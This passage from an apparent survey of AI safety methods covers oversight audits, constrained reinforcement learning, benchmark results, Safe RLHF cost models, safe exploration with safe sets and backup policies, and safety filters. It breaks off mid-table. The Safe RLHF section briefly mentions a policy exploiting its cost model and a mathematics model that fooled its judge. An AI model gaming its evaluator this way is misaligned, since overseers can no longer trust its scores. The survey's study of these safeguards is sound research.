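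Bodkin and colleagues propose testing the overseers as well. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research or code and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If nobody could, development of that piece would stop until somebody did. Such an audit could reveal approvals given without any understanding of the work, though it would not show that the work is correct. They knew of no published safety regime for leading AI developers that requires evidence that people understand the work before development continues.

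## Setting a limit on harm: constrained reinforcement learning

Better oversight improves the scores an agent learns from, but the agent has to act before anyone can score it, and it may do harm in the meantime. Constrained reinforcement learning counts this harm separately from reward and sets a limit on the total.

### A budget instead of a penalty

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book of that name. It gives the agent a second number after each action, the cost, along with a budget d for the total. For the cleaning robot, the cost might be 1 whenever it bumps into furniture and 0 otherwise. The aim is to find the policy π that

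maximises R(π), subject to C(π) ≤ d

where R(π) is the expected total reward of an episode and C(π) is its expected total cost. "Expected" means averaged over many episodes. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget.

A simpler approach is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) shows the problem with this approach using the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the car maximizes its reward by driving recklessly and paying the fines. With a cost budget, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

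Designers often know what rate of harm they can accept but not what penalty would produce it. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle without leaving a safe area. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot's total cost was very high. With a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

Critics object that a constraint only moves the problem of specifying what people want, because somebody still has to define the cost. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) reply that human judgements can train a cost model just as they train a reward model. They also conjecture that prohibitions transfer well between tasks. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product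 may be useless for the next.

### The Lagrangian method

Reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single number. The Lagrangian method therefore combines reward and cost into one score, with an adjustable penalty λ (lambda) that is never negative:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make this score as low as possible. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can push the score down without limit by raising λ. If the policy is within budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves R(π). The policy that scores best against this opponent is therefore the best policy within the budget.

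Training alternates between two steps:

1. Train the policy for a while on reward minus λ times cost.
2. Measure the cost and update the penalty: λ becomes λ + α(C(π) − d), or 0 if that is negative.

Here α is a small step size. The penalty rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

Suppose the cleaning robot has two routines. The fast one earns 10 per shift and causes 8 bumps, the slow one earns 6 and causes 2, and the budget is 5 bumps. If the robot picks the fast routine with probability p, it earns 6 + 4p on average and causes 2 + 6p bumps. The budget allows p = ½ at most, which earns 8. The matching penalty makes the two routines equally good:

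10 − 8λ = 6 − 2λ, so λ = 2/3.

The robot would always choose the fast routine if the penalty were lower, and always the slow routine if it were higher. No fixed penalty on its own makes the robot choose the even mixture.

### Limits on the average and limits on every episode

The best mixture meets the budget, yet half of all shifts end with eight bumps. That may be acceptable if the only concern is the yearly bill for scratched furniture, but not if a sixth bump brings down a shelf.

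Ray and colleagues mention two kinds of limit that fall between an average and a strict maximum. One restricts how often the cost may be high, and the other restricts the average cost of the worst episodes. Each allows the robot a different share of fast shifts:

| Limit | Fast shifts allowed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| The average cost is at most 5 | 50% | 8.0 |
| At most 10% of shifts cost more than 5 | 10% | 6.4 |
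| The worst 10% of shifts cost at most 5 on average | 5% | 6.2 |
| No shift costs more than 5 | 0% | 6.0 |

Expected cost can hide the same danger in a single policy. If the policy causes no bumps in 95% of shifts and 100 in the other 5%, its expected cost is also 5. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) objects that a total cost also spreads the danger of one moment over the whole episode, although a car must keep a safe distance at every moment. Enforcing a limit at every moment requires methods that certify each step in advance or replace a dangerous action before the agent takes it.

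### Why the penalty swings during training

The robot's penalty does not settle at 2/3. Suppose λ starts at 0, α is 0.1, and the robot always chooses the better routine for the current penalty.

| Shift | λ | Routine | Bumps | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast | 8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | Fast | 8 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | Fast | 8 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | Slow | 2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | Fast | 8 | 0.9 |

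From the third shift on, the robot alternates between the routines forever. Its average cost approaches 5, but a developer who stops training at the wrong moment will deploy the fast routine. The usual convergence proofs cover a policy drawn at random from all those used in training, and establish little about the last one.

A smaller α keeps λ closer to 2/3, but the robot still switches. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) reports the same in a small simulated problem, where changing the learning rate altered how often the policy swung but not how far. Neural networks change more gradually than this robot, but λ then tends to overshoot because it keeps rising until the cost drops below the budget.

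One remedy is to adjust λ with a PID controller, a tool from engineering that also responds to the size of the current excess and how fast it is changing. Müller and colleagues instead gave the policy a small bonus for varying its actions and pulled λ slightly towards zero at each update. This damped the swings, and the policy settled close to the best safe one.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

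Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to stay near the budget. Their method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), checks each change before making it:

1. Run the current policy and record what happens.
2. Use the records to estimate the reward and cost of similar policies.
3. Among the policies in a *trust region* around the current one, choose the policy with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost is within the budget.

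The trust region contains the policies whose action probabilities differ from the current policy's by at most δ on average, as measured by KL divergence. CPO also calculates the penalty from scratch at each update, so the penalty cannot lag behind changes in the policy.

The estimates assume that the new policy will visit the same states as the old one, which becomes less accurate as the policies move apart. Achiam and colleagues proved that if CPO solves step 3 exactly, the new policy's cost is at most

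d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest difference, in any state, that choosing one action by the new policy makes to the expected cost.

This guarantee is weak at ordinary settings. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bound allows the cost to exceed the budget by up to 140. If each step has a cost of 0 or 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing. Reducing the permitted excess to 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller, which would make training extremely slow.

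In practice, CPO does not solve step 3 exactly either. With a neural network policy, it assumes that reward and cost change linearly with the network's parameters, and it estimates both from a limited number of episodes. A step that looks safe can therefore exceed the budget. To reduce this risk, CPO shortens a step until the estimates meet the limits. If the policy is over budget and no allowed step would fix this, CPO ignores reward and only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin, called cost shaping, which increases the agent's cost when a learned model predicts that it will soon enter an unsafe state.

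In the experiments, simulated robots ran in circles within a boundary or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while the Lagrangian method usually brought it close only by the end of training. With the Lagrangian method, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, about 350 updates in, and then its cost rose faster than the penalty could. Starting with a penalty of 1,000 kept the simplest robot safe but could greatly reduce its reward.

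*CSPO* (2026) describes a later variant, C-TRPO, which builds the cost limit into the measure of distance between policies. Its updates become more cautious as the policy's cost approaches the limit.

### From Safety Gym to current benchmarks

In 2019, Ray and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Their benchmark, Safety Gym, had 18 tasks in which robots crossed cluttered spaces to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps. The team tested two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with and without a Lagrangian penalty. The table gives results relative to unconstrained PPO.

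| Method | Reward | Final cost above budget | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to staying within the limit, but CPO did not. Ray and colleagues attributed this to CPO's approximation errors on harder tasks. They had also left out cost shaping, although the robots in 2017 had stayed near the limit without it. The Lagrangian methods gave up a lot of reward for safety. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, they earned at most 5% of the reward that PPO earned without a constraint.

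A newer benchmark shows that the choice of method still depends on the task. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safe methods on eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty, again with a budget of 25. It trained each method ten times per task. A method wins a task if it earns the highest reward among those that stay within the budget.

| Method | How it handles cost | Wins out of 24 | Tasks within budget |
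|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPOLag | Lagrangian penalty | 2 | 96% |
| PPOPID | Lagrangian penalty with a PID controller | 1 | 79% |
| PPOSauté | Shows the agent its remaining budget | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | Raises a penalty when the policy breaks the limit | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Trust region | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Improves reward when within budget, otherwise cuts cost | 3 | 58% |

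PPOLag is the most dependable choice when the agent must not exceed the limit, but another method usually earns more reward. Together, P3O and FOCOPS won 14 of the 24 comparisons, but P3O broke the limit on 29% of tasks and FOCOPS on 17%.

Small differences in these rankings mean little. Lowering one training setting unrelated to safety raised the reward of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. The margin of error was also large, typically about 40% of the average score with three training runs, the number used in the 2019 comparison, and 22% with five.

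*ProSh* (2025) reports that, of the five constrained methods it used for comparison, PPOSauté was in most cases the only one that was safe during training. PPOSauté did poorly in CRAX, but the experiments used different tasks and implementations, and the CRAX figures describe the final policy, not its behavior during training. A developer should therefore compare a few methods in a simulation of the intended task instead of relying on a published ranking.

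All these results come from agents that receive precise measurements of their surroundings. When Tomilin and colleagues gave agents camera images instead, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, the agents earned less reward and had more trouble staying within the budget.

### Violations that cannot cancel out

Many CMDP methods ensure safety only once training has converged, as Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out. Theorists measure what happens before that by adding up the violations over all K training episodes. The older measure is

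sum of (C(πₖ) − d)

where πₖ is the policy in episode k. A very safe episode makes this sum smaller, so it can cancel an unsafe one. The stricter measure counts only the excess:

sum of max(0, C(πₖ) − d).

When the cleaning robot alternates between its routines, it is three bumps over budget in one shift and three under in the next. After 1,000 shifts, the older measure gives 0 and the stricter one gives 1,500.

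A useful bound on the stricter measure grows more slowly than K, so that violations above any fixed size become rare. Müller and colleagues gave the first such bound for an efficient Lagrangian-type method, but it grows as K^0.93. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and Castiglioni, 2024) improved this to √K. Ignoring constant factors, this lowers the bound on the total over a million episodes from about 380,000 to 1,000.

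Later papers remove some of the assumptions. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) covers problems where no policy can stay strictly below the budget. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) obtains a √K bound for certain larger problems whose rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes.

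Even these bounds allow some violations, and an agent without prior knowledge cannot be sure of avoiding them. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) achieves zero violations, with high probability, by relying on a policy already known to stay below the budget. Suppose the cleaning robot knows that its slow routine causes 2 bumps per shift and that nothing it tries can cause more than 8. If it uses the slow routine with probability one half in each shift, its expected number of bumps is at most 5 per shift, starting with the first.

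That guarantee applies only to the expected cost, so any single shift may still cause eight bumps. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) consider such a guarantee insufficient when one violation can do damage.

### Separate reward and cost models for language models

A language model trained only on which answers people prefer has to learn a single trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai et al., 2023) separates the two by training a reward model on human comparisons of which of two answers is more helpful, and a cost model on comparisons of which is more harmful. People also label each answer as safe or unsafe, and the cost model uses these labels to score safe answers below zero and unsafe ones above.

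*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the training problem as

maximise average reward − β × KL, subject to average cost ≤ τ

where KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, β (beta) sets how strongly training resists this, and τ (tau) is the budget.

The limit applies to the average cost over all prompts, so harmless answers can offset dangerous ones. If 95 harmless answers each have a cost of −1 and five dangerous ones each have a cost of 10, the average is −0.45, which meets a limit of zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) applies the limit to each prompt instead.

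The cost model can also be wrong. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that a model trained on comparisons must rate one of two harmless answers as more harmful. The safe and unsafe labels should correct for this, but the paper shows two safe answers that a Safe RLHF cost model scored as unsafe. The paper's own cost model learns from labels on single answers instead.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also replaces the moving penalty with a fixed one that applies only to cost above the budget. This avoids the usual problem with fixed penalties, because the designer need only choose a number that is large enough. In the cleaning robot's case, any penalty above 2/3 on the average excess would lead to the even mixture.

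*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires the trained model to meet the limit with high probability, to account for uncertainty in estimating cost from a limited sample. The experiments used three small models, with up to three billion parameters. The researchers scored the answers with their own reward and cost models, so a policy that exploited the cost model would have looked safe, just as Zhou's mathematics model fooled its judge. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends separate reward and cost models to systems that also take images as input.

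### Reporting safety during training and afterwards

An agent may do a great deal of harm during training even if its final policy stays within the cost limit. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the final policy's reward and cost, along with the cost rate, which is the total cost accumulated during training divided by the number of training steps.

In Safety Gym, a cost budget of 25 per 1,000 steps corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025. The simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so a run that met the budget on average over all of training could still include 250,000 unsafe steps. Unsafe steps do no damage in a simulator, but a developer planning to train a real robot needs to know the total.

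The cost rate also doesn't show how much the cost varies over a run. A run that alternates between costs of 0 and 50 has the same rate as one that stays at 25. Plotting the cost over time shows the difference. Reporting the share of episodes without any violation also helps, and *SB-TRPO* (2025) does this in experiments with the budget set to zero.

A policy with no observed violations may still have a nonzero violation rate. If the true chance of a violation is p per episode, the chance of seeing none in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest violation rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n.

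| Episodes without a violation | The true rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Tomilin and colleagues tested each final policy for the number of episodes in the first row. A robot that causes no accidents in 1,000 episodes could still cause about 30 in its next 10,000.

The calculation assumes that the policy stays fixed and that the test episodes resemble real use. A thousand shifts in one tidy office provide little evidence of how the policy will behave in a crowded one. The policy also keeps changing during training, so a lack of violations in earlier episodes does not show that it will be safe after the next update.

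Developers should count unsafe training runs separately from unsafe episodes, because a method that usually produces a safe policy may occasionally produce a dangerous one. If ten training runs all produce safe policies, the true rate of unsafe runs could still be as high as 26% (the upper 95% confidence limit). Testing each policy for more episodes doesn't lower that limit. A developer who will deploy one particular policy should therefore test that policy at length, while one who plans to retrain regularly should also test policies from many separate runs.

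## Staying safe from the first step: confidence bounds, safe sets and backup policies

Constrained training may meet its safety limit only at the end. Safe exploration in the strict sense requires every policy to be safe, including the first, so the agent needs some prior knowledge of its environment.

Yang and colleagues prove that an agent needs more than a known safe starting region to explore further. The agent collects data only inside the region it already considers safe, so to enlarge that region it has to draw conclusions about places it has never visited. It can do this only if nearby places behave similarly. If a floor could change from solid to rotten without warning, for example, the agent could not use its past safe steps to predict whether the next one would be safe.

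Designers can give the agent several kinds of prior knowledge:

- a *safe set* to start from, meaning states or actions already known not to lead to harm
- a smoothness assumption, which limits how quickly safety can change from one place to the next
- a simulator or old recordings, from which the agent can build a rough model of its environment
- a *backup policy*, which is a cautious policy, known to be safe, that can take over at any time

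The methods also differ in what they guarantee. Some keep every state the agent visits above a safety threshold, while others keep only the expected cost of each episode within a budget, as in a CMDP.

### Being able to get back

A state can be harmless in itself but impossible to leave. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives the example of skiing into a valley with no lift. Most exploration methods assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. That assumption is false for a helicopter, which cannot recover from a crash.

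Moldovan and Abbeel therefore define safety as the ability to return. Suppose someone recalls the agent at an unannounced time. A policy is safe at level δ if

P(the agent gets back to its starting state) ≥ δ.

They show that three simpler definitions fail. The first labels each state or action as safe or unsafe. Suppose a robot has a 2% chance of breaking a weak floorboard each time it crosses. The robot has a 98% chance of getting home after one crossing but only a 36% chance after 50, so safety depends on the whole policy.

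The second definition requires only that some way back exists. Suppose a robot rolls down a ramp it cannot climb. At the bottom, one corridor leads back to the start and another leads into a pit, and the robot cannot tell which is which. A way back certainly exists, but the robot has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

The third definition uses the average of all the possible environments. If a door is locked in one of two equally likely buildings, the door in the average building opens half the time. A robot could get through that door by trying repeatedly, but if the real door is locked, it will never open.

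Deciding whether any policy meets the proper definition is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. It subtracts a penalty wherever the result of a move is uncertain, which makes the agent more cautious than necessary. In one small test, the real chance of getting stuck was 20%, but the method estimated 40%.

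They also simulated a rover on a map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of getting back | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
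| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover with a safety requirement based on the average map did equally badly, even when the requirement was set at 98%. Among the rovers that had to be able to return, the less cautious ones learned more, but few operators would accept a 30% chance of losing a rover.

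### Growing a safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) studies a simpler problem in which the agent chooses settings instead of moving around. One application is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord to help injured patients recover. Some stimulation patterns may hurt the patient, so a doctor would start with patterns similar to ones already known to be safe.

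Their algorithm, SafeOpt, relies on a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that estimates an unknown function at every point and gives a margin of error, which is narrow near measured points and wide elsewhere. Each point x has a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) on its true value. SafeOpt needs a safety threshold h, a starting set of safe points and a number L, the most that the value can change per unit of distance. It then repeats these steps:

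1. Update the bounds using all measurements so far. The bounds may tighten but never loosen.
2. Add a point x′ to the safe set if some safe point x satisfies l(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. List the *expanders*, which are safe points where a high measurement could add new points to the safe set.
4. List the safe points that could still turn out to be the best setting.
5. Measure the point on either list with the widest gap between its bounds.

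Suppose the threshold is 1.0 and the value changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance. One point has a lower bound of 2.0 and an upper bound of 2.6. Another point at distance d is certainly safe if

2.0 − 0.5d ≥ 1.0, so d ≤ 2.

SafeOpt therefore adds every point within 2 units. If the true value were 2.6, points up to 3.2 units away would also qualify, so the original point is an expander and may be worth measuring again.

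Suppose SafeOpt next measures a point 2 units to the right until the lower bound there reaches 1.8. It can then add points up to 1.6 units further, so the safe set extends 3.6 units from the starting point. If the lower bound had stayed at 1.0, the set would have stopped growing in that direction.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt tries only safe settings and eventually finds one almost as good as the best it can safely reach. The failure probability δ applies to the whole run, not to each measurement.

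### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

Suppose the value in this example can actually fall by 1.0 per unit, rather than the assumed 0.5. A point 2 units away could then have a value of 0, far below the threshold, and only points within 1 unit are certain to be safe. In two dimensions, SafeOpt would classify a circle with four times the correct area as safe. Measuring the first point more often would not help, because the error comes from the assumed rate.

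Assuming too high a value is safer but slows the agent down. If the designer assumes 1.0 and the true value is 0.5, SafeOpt adds points within 1 unit when it could have added points within 2.

Choosing L from data is risky because the function may be steeper just outside the safe set than anywhere observed so far. Sui and colleagues mention the option of adding points without L, whenever the Gaussian process puts a point's lower bound above the threshold. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* also works directly from the Gaussian process, and criticises most earlier methods for needing an extra critical setting. Both approaches avoid choosing L but still assume smoothness, because the Gaussian process's bounds depend on how smooth the designer expects the function to be.

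### Adding safe routes

SafeOpt can measure any point in its safe set at any time, but a rover has to drive there. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extend the method to agents that move. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, adds a state only if it passes three tests:

1. The bounds and the smoothness assumption show that the state is above the threshold.
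2. The agent can reach it in one step from the current safe set.
3. The agent can get back to that set through states that also pass the first test.

The floor of a crater might pass the first test because it is flat, but if the only way out is too steep, it fails the third and the rover stays away. Among the places that pass every test, the algorithm picks the most uncertain expander and sends the rover there by the shortest safe route.

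Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent explores everything it can safely reach without entering an unsafe state or getting stuck. They assume that the agent knows exactly where each action leads and has to learn only which states are safe. Moldovan and Abbeel showed that sets of safe states are not enough in general, but they work here because each action always has the same result, so a safe route stays safe however often the agent uses it.

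### Stability guarantees

Many robots lack an exact model of where their actions lead. Berkenkamp and colleagues introduced a method in 2017 that learns a model of the robot's motion. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the method treats safety as stability and certifies it with a Lyapunov function, which is somewhat like a measure of energy. If the function's value falls at every step, the robot moves towards a resting point and cannot leave the region where it started.

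Because the model is uncertain, the value must fall even in the worst plausible case. Suppose a pendulum is in a state with a value of 4.0, and the model predicts 3.2 after the next step. With a margin of error of 0.5, the value could be at most 3.7, so the step is safe. With a margin of 1.0, it could be as high as 4.2, so the state stays outside the safe region. The region grows as more data narrows the margins.

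Stability suits tasks with a natural resting point, such as balancing. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) point out two practical drawbacks of the 2017 method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Someone has to reset the system by hand at every time step, and the computer has to divide the possible states into a grid to calculate the safe region.

### Four methods from 2026

Recent methods start from different kinds of prior knowledge. Wendl and colleagues start with a cautious policy, Vignola and colleagues with a rough model of the environment, Murali and colleagues with a few safe states, and Yang and colleagues with a list of everything each action might do.

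| Method | Prior knowledge | Guarantee | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wendl and colleagues | A policy that is safe under every plausible model, and smoothness limits | Expected cost stays within budget in every episode, with high probability | Simulation and a model race car |
| Vignola and colleagues | A model with a known limit on its error, and at least one policy that is safe despite that error | Expected cost stays within budget in every episode, with high probability | Simulation and a model race car |
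| Murali and colleagues | Safe starting states, the result of every action, and a smoothness limit | Every visited state is safe, with high probability | Simulation |
| Yang and colleagues | Possible results of every action, a safe starting zone, and a smoothness limit | Every visited state is safe, if the true results are among those listed | Simulation |

### Keeping enough budget for the backup policy

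The method of Wendl and colleagues, SOOPER, lets a learning policy act as long as the cautious policy could still finish the episode within the budget. Before each action, it checks whether

cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking this action and then handing over < budget.

The formula in the paper also discounts later costs. Suppose the budget is 25 and a car has used 12. If the proposed action followed by the cautious policy is estimated to cost at most 9, the total is at most 21, so the car takes the action. Later the car has used 18 and the estimate is 8. The total could reach 26, which is over budget, so the cautious policy acts instead.

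The pessimistic estimate includes a penalty wherever the learned model is uncertain. As the agent gathers data, the penalty shrinks and the cautious policy takes over less often.

SOOPER trains the learning policy inside its model of the environment, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have taken over, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have collected from there. The learner therefore benefits from staying in control only where it can do better. It also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain.

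Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, five times each. They trained the cautious policies under slightly wrong physics and then continued training under the correct physics. SOOPER was the only one of the four methods whose average cost stayed within the limit on every task. Each average covers 128 episodes, so individual episodes may have exceeded the limit.

In a hardware experiment, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Its cautious policy came from a simulator. Across five training runs, the car ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy and kept its average cost within the limit throughout.

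### Checking many possible environments

Vignola and colleagues randomly sample many possible versions of the environment and accept a policy only if it stays within the budget in all of them. They also lower the budget slightly, in case none of the versions matches the real environment exactly.

The guarantee requires at least one version to be close to the truth. If each has a probability p of being close, the number needed for a failure probability of δ is

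M ≥ log δ / log(1 − p).

In the theory, p shrinks exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. Suppose a random version has a 10% chance of being close for each quantity, and δ is 5%:

| Quantities in the state | Chance that one version is close | Versions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 1% | 299 |
| 5 | 0.001% | About 300,000 |

Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer are enough in practice, but then the proof no longer applies.

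The method also requires each policy to visit a minimum amount of uncertain territory, whereas SOOPER encourages exploration with a bonus. If the policy with the highest expected reward already meets the minimum, the agent uses that policy. When no safe policy can meet it, little is left to learn and exploration ends. The researchers prove that this happens after a finite number of episodes.

In two simulated balancing tasks, the method stayed within the limit in every episode. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks, which agrees with Moldovan and Abbeel's finding on the Mars map.

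Vignola and colleagues also trained a race car, starting from recordings of real driving. They set a limit on the energy the car lost in collisions with the tyres. Over three training runs, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit, while the version that used only an average estimate lost more energy in collisions. The paper reports most of these results as graphs, without exact figures.

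### Making safe exploration cheaper to compute

Doubling the number of measurements makes a Gaussian process take about eight times as much computation, which is a problem for a planetary rover with a small computer. Murali and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Their method stores a few running totals for each square on the map, so a new measurement takes the same time to process however many came before.

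The rest works much like SafeMDP, and in a second phase the agent pursues reward inside its safe set. The simpler estimate's margin of error is always at least L × λ, where λ is the distance over which it averages. The experiments used L = 0.08 and λ = 1, so the margin was at least 0.08.

That small margin makes the guarantee about reward weak. The final policy's total reward is provably within

2 × margin / (1 − γ)

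of the best safe policy's. With γ = 0.99, this comes to at least 16. If no single reward exceeds 1, the highest possible total is 100, so the guarantee allows a substantial loss.

On a simulated map of Martian terrain, about a sixth of the ground was too steep to be safe. The new method took 0.8 seconds of computing time and entered no unsafe states, while an earlier method based on Gaussian processes took 10.7 seconds and entered one.

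Murali and colleagues also report that their method certified 1,979 safe states, nearly three times as many as the earlier method. The map had only 1,600 squares, so this figure cannot be a count of different squares. The earlier method also used a rule that stops exploration early, so comparing the methods' speed is more informative than comparing their safe sets. The new method's main weakness is that it needs more steps to expand its safe set.

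### When exploration can go no further

A better model lets the agent explore a larger safe zone, and a larger zone provides data for a better model. Yang and colleagues study where this cycle ends. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. Find the largest zone that the agent can stay inside forever, whatever the current model allows to happen.
2. Collect data throughout that zone, and use the smoothness assumption to rule out possible results of actions outside it.

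The zone never shrinks, and the model's uncertainty never grows. When both stop changing, the agent has reached what Yang and colleagues call the equilibrium of safe exploration. Finding the best possible model in the second step is NP-hard, so the practical version rules out only the easier cases.

In three simulated tasks, the agent never violated a constraint. It explored all of the true safe zone in a simple motion task with position and speed, 96% in a task where a unicycle had to avoid an obstacle, and only 52% in a pendulum task. In the pendulum task, either nothing more could be explored safely or the practical version had failed to rule out some results.

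The outcome in the simple motion task depended heavily on the agent's prior knowledge. The researchers gave the agent exact knowledge of its movements in a small area around the resting point, then varied the size of that area and the assumed smoothness limit, whose true value was 1.73.

| Radius of the known area | Assumed limit | Share of the safe zone explored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 0.04% |
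| 1 | 1.73 | 0.44% |
| 2 | 1.73 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.90 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.84% |

Raising the assumed limit from 1.90 to 2.00 stopped exploration almost immediately. Yang and colleagues advise starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent makes progress, but never going below the true value. This is difficult because the designer usually doesn't know the true value, and an accident may be the first sign that the assumed one is too low. Yang and colleagues did not test values that were too low.

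### What caution costs

A cautious agent may never find the best solution. If an excellent setting lies beyond a band of dangerous ones, SafeOpt cannot cross the band to reach it. The guarantee of Vignola and colleagues likewise covers only policies the agent can reach through a series of small, safe changes. A designer who knows a safe starting point on the other side can begin a second exploration there.

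Cautious exploration is also slow. In the proof for SafeOpt, the number of measurements grows at least in proportion to 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best reachable setting. Halving ε therefore takes at least four times as many measurements, many of which only confirm that the next setting is safe.

The most serious limit is the number of quantities that describe the situation. If an agent needs ten test points to cover the range of one quantity, it needs 100 for two and a million for six. Yang and colleagues' simple motion task had 6,355 state-action combinations, and the computing time can grow with the cube of that number. Adding a third quantity with 40 possible values would multiply the worst-case time by 64,000.

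The race car experiments avoided this problem by using groups of neural networks, which need no grid, and measuring uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. The proofs require the true environment to lie within the model's margins of error, and nothing guarantees this for neural networks. The evidence for safety on hardware is therefore experimental and limited. Even if all five runs in one experiment were safe, the true share of unsafe runs could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. If all three runs in the other experiment were safe, it could be as high as 63%.

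## Blocking dangerous actions: shields, safety filters and human intervention

Instead of certifying a whole policy in advance, an engineer can check each action just before the agent carries it out. The component that does this is a shield, or safety filter. Even an untrained policy is then safe to run, provided the check is right. Each step goes as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts what the action could lead to.
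3. If the prediction is acceptable, the agent carries out the action. If not, the filter replaces it, sometimes with an action from a backup policy.
4. The learner receives a reward and a record of the step.

The filter can be a program or a person, and permission checks for software agents follow the same design.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) sets out what a safety check must do to give a hard guarantee. The check may reject some safe actions, but it must never pass an unsafe one. Each action it passes must also leave at least one safe action available afterwards. Otherwise, the check could let a car speed towards a wall until it was too late to brake.

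They group the methods by how they change the action:

| Method | Treatment of unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| Replacement | The filter substitutes a random safe action, or one from a failsafe controller |
| Projection | The filter substitutes the nearest safe action |
| Masking | The policy can choose only among safe actions |

In simulations of a pendulum and a small drone, all three methods kept the system safe. Replacement, one of the simplest, gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms. The safety guarantee requires a model that covers everything the real system might do, and many systems have no such model.

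### What to tell the learner

Suppose the cleaning robot proposes to mop the electrical outlet. The filter makes it mop the next tile instead, and the robot earns a reward of 1. What the robot learns depends on how the designer records this step:

| Training record | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| "Mop the outlet" earned 1 | The robot keeps proposing it and always needs the filter |
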